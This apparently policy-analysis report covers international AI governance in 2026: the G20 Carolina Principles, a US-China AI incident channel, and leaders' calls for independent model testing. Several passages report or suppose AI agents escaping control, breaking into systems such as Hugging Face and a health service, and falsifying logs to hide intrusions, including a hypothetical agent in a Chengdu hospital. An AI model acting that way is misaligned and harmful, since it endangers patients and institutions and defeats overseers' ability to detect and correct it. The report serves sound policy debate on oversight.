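In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, Stan (2026) argues that governments cite language agreed at the G20 when they act at home. Suppose a technology minister proposes an agency to test frontier models before release. A finance minister who doesn't want to pay for it can reply that the country has already agreed, along with China, the United States and the European Union, to rely on existing regulators where possible. The technology minister can cite the same text in response, but now has to show that the problem is novel.

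Press coverage of the principles could have more influence than the official text. A legislator who saw only TechRepublic's headline, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, would think that their country had promised not to create a regulator.

Later negotiators also tend to start from agreed text, because anyone who wants to change it has to reopen a settled argument. But older texts can lose prominence. The ministers at Chapel Hill acknowledged the G20's 2019 AI principles in a single sentence before turning to public services.

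There is little evidence of any effect so far. The British government published the ministers' statement on its website two days after the meeting, but that is routine and does not show that the statement changed a decision.

### What the principles do not cover

The Carolina Principles concern regulation, so they do not discourage governments from creating testing institutes without regulatory powers, such as UK AISI. The ministers' longer statement encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is a large part of what these institutes do. But neither text mentions the institutes or their network, or offers them money or access to models.

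Existing regulators keep their powers, and existing laws remain in force. The ministers justified relying on these regulators by citing their expertise and enforcement tools. The EU's AI Act is one of the "applicable legal frameworks" that the ministers promised to respect, even though it covers many sectors at once and the American hosts dislike it. Companies that want a weaker AI Act could cite the aim of updating rules that no longer suit the technology, but the act's supporters could also cite it to ask for stricter rules if models become more dangerous.

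The principles leave room for a new AI regulator. A government could argue that testing a general-purpose model before release is a novel problem that existing law doesn't address. The ministers also called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. The United States probably wanted this clause to protect against global rules, but it equally protects a country that regulates more strictly than the United States would like.

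### Sector regulators and general-purpose models

The American case for relying on existing regulators is good for most uses of AI. A medical regulator knows how a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, and a bank supervisor knows how unfair lending decisions happen. Both can already punish companies. A new AI agency would have to hire staff and learn these fields, and companies might have to satisfy two regulators with different demands. Patients could also wait longer for a tool that would have found their cancer, and the ministers wanted governments to consider this kind of harm from delay. Huang added that governments should regulate actual harm and leave companies responsible for developing the technology safely.

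However, sector regulators generally assess a product for a particular use, and usually none of them examines the underlying general-purpose model before its release. A medical regulator may test a scan reader built on a frontier model without checking whether the same model can break into a hospital's network, and an attacker won't apply for approval to use it that way. By the time the health, banking and energy regulators each notice the problem, the model may already be on sale. If regulators waited for actual harm, as Huang suggests, they would act only after a hospital had been attacked. TechRepublic also argues that the G20's approach leaves the work to agencies poorly equipped to deal with autonomous systems.

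The United States itself does not rely only on sector regulators. Altman confirmed the week of the meeting that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). The review was voluntary, and the security agencies lead such reviews under the June order.

A defender of the American position could fairly reply that this shows a country can test models without creating a regulator. That works while companies cooperate, and it works better for a government with legal authority over the main developers than for the rest of the G20. A technical institute could also test the model while sector regulators decide what a bad result means for hospitals or banks.

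### Reservations from Canada and the European Commission

Canada said before the meeting that its delegation would call for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety". Virkkunen supported innovation but warned afterwards that attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she told Bloomberg. Neither Canada nor the Commission blocked the text.

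Virkkunen played down the differences with the United States, pointing out that American lawsuits often lead to similar safeguards. She also told Axios that the EU was working on its own plan for testing models before release and giving trusted partners access, and was discussing the subject with other G7 members. The EU could therefore sign the Carolina Principles without giving up its own policy, but it had not persuaded the G20 to adopt that policy.

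Some executives wanted more than the ministers agreed to. Hassabis asked the G20 to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). Infocom reported that Altman raised the need for international standards and oversight.

### The warning to finance ministers

G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to them beforehand as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which G20 leaders strengthened after the 2008 crash. He warned that the most immediate concern about AI was the effect of frontier models on cyber risk (FSB, 2026). These models might make attacks faster, larger and cheaper, and a serious attack could undermine confidence in the whole financial system.

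Bailey wrote that "the risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). According to Seers, he also warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. He asked authorities to prioritize safe and responsible model release "on a global basis", and told financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack.

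Bailey did not propose a new AI regulator, and a government could try to meet his request through existing agencies. However, the FSB's members supervise banks and markets, so they can make a bank test its defences but cannot hold back a model. The board said it was considering what it could do within its mandate. It has also published practices to help financial institutions manage AI, though it did not write them specifically for frontier models, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*.

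The innovation ministers adopted their texts two days after the FSB published Bailey's warning, but the texts contain no commitment on how companies should release frontier models. Bailey had raised the question with the same governments, and at Chapel Hill itself Hassabis had asked for safety tests. The omission is reasonable evidence of the American hosts' power to set the agenda. By choosing a programme about innovation, they made it easy to leave the subject out without anyone having to reject it.

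### The leaders' summit in Florida

As of 4 December 2026, the leaders had neither adopted nor rejected the principles. Their summit is due on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. Bloomberg reported in September that they would receive the principles there for formal adoption.

If disagreements on other subjects prevent leaders from agreeing on a joint text at the Florida summit, the principles may remain agreed only by ministers. Oskolkova (2026) reports in *The US wants to legitimise Trump's tariff wars at the G20 summit* that negotiators plan a final round of talks on 11 and 12 December and remain divided over American proposals to rewrite the rules of world trade. The G20's foreign ministers had already failed to agree on a joint text that autumn, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, issued a chairman's statement in his own name.

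The United States had also been trying to shorten the leaders' agenda. Two members of national delegations told the South China Morning Post that American negotiators wanted to confine it to immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade" (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). AI was not on that list, although the talks the delegates described took place two months before Chapel Hill.

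### Britain's plans for 2027

Britain takes over the presidency next and wants to use it very differently. In November 2025, when Britain confirmed that it would host, the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* presented the summit as a way to promote growth, trade and investment. But Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told the UN on 22 September that he would put AI "at the heart" of the presidency. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" to provide transparency and access and make AI development safe, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

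Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham announces an AI alliance with the US* (2026) reports that, in the same speech, he recalled how small working groups had agreed on principles that each country then put into practice. He also praised UK AISI's work with the United States and leading developers. Britain hopes the institute's work will help it mediate between the United States and China, according to an Economist report relayed by Prime's *The Economist names the main theme of the G20 summit* (2026). Burnham admitted it would be hard to find rules both countries could accept.

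He gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that he wanted a G20 "compact" on AI, and that his principles included human control, transparency, independent verification of AI development and wider benefits. He quoted a letter from UK AISI, which stressed its uncertainty but warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

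An expert finding had therefore reached a head of government, who repeated it in public, including the uncertainty. It is unclear whether the compact would give the institute and its counterparts a right to examine models. Independent verification would require some such right, which the Carolina Principles do not require. Bailey has also called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Smout and Piper in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*.

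The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. According to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *'Coalition of the Willing' for AI*, few people know what form the compact will take, and it will need the consent of the United States and China. One person familiar with the government's discussions suggested starting with a group of willing countries. Politico expected Burnham to make no substantive announcement when he takes over the presidency from Trump in Florida, and to begin with private talks.

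## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, whose consent Andy Burnham needs for his G20 compact, have also been dealing with each other directly. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. When they met again in November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or which incidents it would cover, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

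### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI at their California summit in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led for the United States, and the foreign ministry led for China. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and never announced a second round.

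In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Neither had to disclose anything about its weapons, so the promise was easy to make, but no one could check whether they kept it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and discussed a "Board of Trade" to manage tariff cuts. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026). Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week and agreed to a channel.

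### Two accounts of the September agreement

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the fact sheet that the White House published late on 25 September. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version. The two governments' versions differ mainly in what they call the technology.

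| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

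The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept the older term. The difference is probably harmless, though it could give an official an excuse not to report an incident. Trump's officials use the new term for AI in general, whereas most researchers use it for a system far more capable than any human. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July would not meet the researchers' definition. A reporting threshold based on what a system did would avoid this dispute.

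The leaders also described their aims differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The dialogue is part of the trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That count leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who lead the two sides, are senior enough to get an answer from their leaders, which the officials in Geneva may not have been.

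But they also negotiate over tariffs and chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, under a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Three days later China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed recent American trade restrictions, as Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels* reported. Either government could delay the AI dialogue to gain something on trade. Trump and Xi still discussed AI that week, so the arrangement has survived one trade dispute.

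### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they were setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the dialogue was established, in his words, "at President Trump's direction". EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing, so an exchange on testing may be only an American hope.

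Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

This goes further than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Neither government included it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, adds that American officials have not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only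 the operation as a whole.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism, but the report was published beforehand and so is weak evidence that they met. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen does not settle the question, because presidents can discuss AI without anyone working out how one government would alert the other.

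There is also no public evidence that CAISI or a Chinese safety body took part in either round. UDN names He and Bessent as the chairs of the September talks and mentions no technical organisation. Governments seldom publish full delegation lists, so specialists may have attended.

### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent, and the agent escapes onto the internet and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies some passwords, alters the logs to hide the intrusion and goes quiet. The hospital's engineers notice strange traffic from American servers but can't tell whether it comes from a criminal, the NSA or a runaway program.

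In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. VOA reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia is an American ally, but if such an intrusion occurred between the United States and China, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

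The American government can't warn China about an escape it hasn't heard about. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. In September, neither government promised to do so.

California has had a partial version since January 2026. Large developers must report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the law's clause on loss of control covers incidents that cause death or injury, so the Chengdu intrusion might not qualify. A report to the state also might not reach Washington in time. The Super Intelligence Force may recommend a better system in its review of incident reporting.

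Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cyber incidents, within an hour for critical infrastructure. The Chinese government would therefore probably learn quickly that somebody had broken into the hospital, but not whose agent had done it.

Triolo thinks a likely trigger for an alert would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Chengdu intrusion would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's, because the hospital involved is still working.

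A low threshold would produce many alerts, some trivial, and companies would resent having their mistakes reported to a rival government. With a high threshold, China would hear about the agent only after it had harmed patients. One compromise would be to require a short, early notice whenever an agent enters a hospital, power grid or similar system, even if nothing has broken.

Neither government has published a threshold. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, republished from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, shows that basic questions were still open after the September summit. Its writer had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. The topics it suggested for the November dialogue included what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how fast, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. The article also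 called for more countries to have a say, in line with China's support for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

**Staff who can check an alert.** American specialists would have to compare the times, addresses, accounts and commands in the company's record of the training run with those in the hospital's logs. Because the agent altered those logs, the company's record might be the only reliable one. Chinese engineers would want to know whether the agent was still active and how to remove it.

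They would also need a reason to believe it was an accident. A government caught spying could blame a runaway agent, and the NSA has reportedly used an AI model in real cyberattacks. A phone call from Bessent would not rule out deliberate spying, but records that Chinese specialists could compare with their own might help to do so.

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutions or new regulators. The governments have not named an office for them.

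**Protection of sensitive information.** To help the hospital, the American side might have to disclose which software flaw the agent had used. If other hospitals, including American ones, run the same software, this disclosure would give a rival a way into their systems. The Chinese side would similarly worry about sharing logs that contain patient records and a map of the hospital's network.

Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details. In the Chengdu case, the Americans could immediately send the addresses the agent was using and instructions for blocking it, but withhold details of the flaw until the software maker had fixed it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects such information. Neither government has published rules for protecting it or said whether its intelligence agencies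 could use what the other sends. If either government promised that they would not, the other would find the promise almost impossible to check.

Most alerts should never reach a president. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The hospital case might qualify if patients were in danger or China was preparing to retaliate. Bessent and He could presumably carry the message, but neither government has said when they must do so or what the recipient must do next.

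An incident channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Who could sit at each end

CAISI is an obvious candidate for the American side of the channel, although Chinese officials may not regard it as neutral after it evaluated DeepSeek. CISA knows more about defending a hospital, so the two would probably have to share the work, as they did on October's guidance about runaway agents.

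China has no single equivalent. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 to represent the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Its members, which include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry, can test models and compare methods with foreigners. But the association does not appear to have the power to demand a company's records, and it is not an emergency service. CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, would be the better counterpart for a live break-in, since it already handles cyber incidents.

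Each country therefore probably needs cyber responders to stop the agent and model testers to explain why it behaved as it did. If Treasury and trade officials set the threshold without consulting either group, they will have bypassed their experts. There is no evidence that they have set one yet.

The testers would be most useful in the exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent described. American officials will find it awkward to share much while their own testing framework is secret, but they could start with the public guidance from the institutes' network.

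Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the dialogue to extend to what developers must do before they release a system. This is sensible, since shared test methods are of little use if developers can skip the tests, but it is much harder to achieve while American reviews remain voluntary.

### What leaders can and cannot supply

There is a good case that only the leaders could have opened this channel. China is not in the institutes' network. Scientists from both countries talk at conferences and serve together on the UN panel, but they can't commit their governments to report an accident. An official who passed technical details to a rival without permission might well face an investigation. A president can give that permission and may be able to protect the official from the political reaction.

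Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most US-China relations would allow. If he is right, it would be unfair to blame the leaders for failing to agree on a full set of procedures in one week.

The military channels between the two countries support this argument but also show its limits. China cancelled several of them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed to restart them in November 2023. Leaders had to reopen the channels, but specialists who know how near-collisions happen do the work. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November 2026, and a maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November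 to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

A better model may be the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea, and trained staff at the centers then exchanged standard messages around the clock about missile launches and other matters. Their job was easier in that treaties defined what they had to report and both sides could detect a missile launch independently. An AI agent may leave few traces, and its own developer may not know where it went.

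The AI channel would still be somewhat useful without technical staff. Xi could ask Trump about the Chengdu intrusion before ordering a response, and a day's delay might prevent a serious mistake. But Trump would have to ask the company what had happened and pass on its answer, which nobody in Beijing could check.

Reliance on the leaders also makes the channel vulnerable to their changes of mood. Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. In the same week, Fox News reported him saying that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint. Officials could cite these remarks to argue either for or against regulation.

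Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. They could make the channel more useful there without agreeing on regulation. Each could name an office that will answer alerts at any hour, and tell its staff to begin with a practice exercise.

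## New institutions proposed by leaders

Most governments have no part in the US-China dialogue, and in the autumn of 2026 some of their leaders asked for arrangements that include more countries. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. Emmanuel Macron gathered signatures for a Paris Call on 9 November, and two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a common framework on AI risk at a summit in Barbados. All three appeals included independent evaluation of models. China's World AI Cooperation Organization and a Geneva commission of heads of state and company chiefs had both taken shape in July, but it is much less clear that either will be involved in testing.

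### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Alexander Stubb of Finland and Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories cite AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model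 crosses a capability threshold.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports counted 22 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

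Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya were among the first to sign. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. The French-language report *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026) also lists Japan, India and South Korea as absent. Half of the ten members of the institutes' network were therefore missing at the launch, including the two with the best-known testing bodies.

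It is unclear what the leaders meant by "mandatory". The Call is not binding, and it addresses the request to companies. A company can require only its own staff to carry out testing, and it can later drop that rule. Only governments could make testing a legal duty, and the leaders did not ask them to do so.

The leaders also did not define a qualified evaluator. Three days earlier, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which could fill the gap. Several company chiefs had just called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and the signatories set conditions for doing this credibly. Under the letter's conditions, an evaluator should keep full editorial control over its findings, and no frontier developer should own or govern it, have other significant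 business with it, or pay it anything that depends on the result. The signatories also held that companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.

A public institute easily meets the conditions on ownership and payment. The condition on editorial control is harder to meet, since American officials stopped CAISI from publishing its model reports in June. Some experienced testing firms might also fail the conditions because they do other work for developers, so there could be fewer evaluators to choose from at first. That seems acceptable if the alternative is to let each developer decide who is qualified.

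### Convening states at a threshold

If it worked, convening states when a model crosses a threshold would solve part of the problem with the hospital finding. Governments would first agree on a threshold, such as the ability to shut down a hospital network without human help. An institute that saw a model cross it would alert the new institution, which could arrange a second test and call governments together. The finding would no longer have to pass through one ministry after another or wait for the annual summit. But governments would also have to agree beforehand on what they could do once they met, or the developer might release the model while they talked.

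The leaders set no thresholds. Ministers at Seoul had promised to develop proposals for common thresholds by February 2025, but the work lapsed, so a new promise to explore the subject deserves some scepticism. Thresholds could also discourage careful testing. If a result just above a threshold triggered an international meeting, a developer and its government would both have a reason to prefer less thorough testers. Requiring a second institute to repeat important tests would help counter this incentive.

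The leaders wrote that the institution should "enable" verification, which may mean it would supply methods and training while national institutes did the testing. This arrangement would build on the institutes' network. If the institution instead had its own laboratories, it would compete with the institutes for a small number of specialists, but it could serve countries that have no institute.

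Campaigners wanted much more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. Aguirre also wanted governments to halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Most of the signatory governments have no regulator that could license a model. They could act sooner on Aguirre's other demand, to exclude from their markets companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

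### The Paris Call

Macron's meeting on 9 November continued the contacts between leaders and AI executives that began at the Évian lunch. It had about 50 participants, some by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The participants included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the US Treasury secretary, and executives from seven companies.

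Fewer governments signed than attended. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six that signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control. The main new signatories were ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Hugging Face signed too, four months after OpenAI's agents had attacked it. The list did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, represented by Yoshua Bengio.

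The list then grew quickly. By the Barbados summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, while Gill gave 17 states and 10 developers. Britain and Japan may therefore have joined since the first day.

The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would concentrate on loss of control and on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also recognised that the institutes' network could help make test methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. This was better for the institutes than Évian, where the leaders had not mentioned the network. But the signatories did not give the network a mandate, a question to answer, a deadline or any money.

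They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. A government with no testers could then compare results on several models without piecing them together from company reports. The repository's value will depend on who decides which findings are sensitive. If developers decide for their own models, they will be tempted to withhold embarrassing results on security grounds. The institutes had not settled this question by February.

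The companies went further on access than they are known to have gone at Évian. According to ABC Color's account of a communiqué from the French presidency, developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, to inform the public about the models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to strengthen internal oversight. The promise of access is weaker than a right to it. A company could keep the promise by giving an evaluator one week of access after release, but the hospital testers would need several weeks before release.

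Developers are also to set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. This could stop a runaway agent that depends on the developer's servers, but not an open model that people have already downloaded. Some signatories publish such models. The communiqué also leaves open whether a government could order an interruption or only the developer could.

The signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter a good deal where institutes lack access, because an employee might reveal a dangerous test result that outsiders were not allowed to see. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

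The declaration's signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. This commitment has practical meaning in the European Union, which has binding rules for general-purpose models, but not yet in countries whose authorities have set no such standards.

Libnanews (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or system of sanctions. Nobody would have expected detailed sanctions from a voluntary declaration, but the signatories could easily have set a date for the first shared results. A deadline had already helped with the Seoul company commitments.

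The leaders of Britain and Japan both mentioned their countries' AI testing institutes. Andy Burnham, who wants AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, offered the expertise of UK AISI, according to Libnanews. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, cited the expertise of Japan's institute and called for more exchanges on assessing risk, but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways. Her position suits the institutes fairly well, because they can compare test results even when their governments regulate differently. Neither leader was on the first day's list of signatories, and four of the six governments on it have no seat of their own in the institutes' network. The Paris Call will need help from some of the countries that attended without signing if it is to produce many tests.

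### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated text and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Beforehand, Gill expected the participants to include ministers from Norway and Finland, company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN scientific panel.

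Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to the news agency dpa-AFX. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Gill had explained that countries would use it as a structure for building their own safety arrangements, and that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

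In his opening speech, Guterres rejected a single model for every country. He wanted national approaches to work together through comparable assessments and common terms, and countries to become better at testing AI in their own conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The institutes' network already does something close to this for its ten members.

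The case for involving the UN is that most countries are not members of the network. Gill cited figures from the *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If an AI agent broke into a hospital in a country without such a team, a foreign institute might discover the break-in and find nobody able to act on its warning. The Call for Control and the Paris Call both include requests for better incident reporting. The organisers said more about affected countries at Bridgetown than elsewhere.

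The timetable looks too short. Guterres asked countries to develop the framework within the next year, according to an AFP report relayed by Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, and The Brussels Times reported the same deadline. UN members took most of a year to agree on the details of the scientific panel, which cannot make recommendations. An agreement on who may examine unreleased models would be much more contentious. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, although he said he would urge his successor to pay particular attention to control of AI.

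The hosts' closing statement was a political appeal without firm funding, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported. It is still unclear which governments will formally support it.

The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions that cooperate on building AI expertise. These could complement the safety institutes by teaching more countries to run tests from the manual the institutes published in July. If the UN developed separate methods, however, the centres would duplicate the institutes' work, and a small government could receive two results for the same model with no way to compare them. Inviting the heads of the institutes to Bridgetown was a sensible first step towards avoiding this.

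### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. According to Brookings, twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The city is also its provisional headquarters. These governments have agreed to create a specific organisation, which the leaders behind the autumn appeals have not done.

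Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen their cooperation on innovation. It is unclear from that description whether the organisation will test models. The 29 governments could give it a useful role in testing, because China has legal authority over its own leading developers and the other members could ask China for access to their models before release.

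China also has people who could do the work. Zeng, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the group that wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which included specialists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tencent and several foreign universities. They complained that AI governance was becoming more fragmented and proposed a global framework centred on the UN. They saw China's plan for the organisation as contributing to this effort, but a separate body in Shanghai could equally add to the fragmentation, especially if it developed tests that the institutes did not accept.

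Another Chinese initiative is more clearly about testing. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology called on organisations around the world to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. It made the call at a Geneva summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. If the new organisation in Shanghai adopted that initiative and compared methods with the institutes' network, China and the network's members would have a technical link that does not depend on Trump and Xi.

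### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU also helped create the AI for Good Global Commission. ITU secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched it on 2 July with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and government from countries such as Estonia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

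The commission builds on an earlier ITU body that promoted broadband. At its first meeting, on 8 July, it chose the 2.2 billion people still offline as its priority. Executives who build networks and data centres can do a lot to connect them, so it makes more sense for these executives to sit on this commission than on a body that judged their models.

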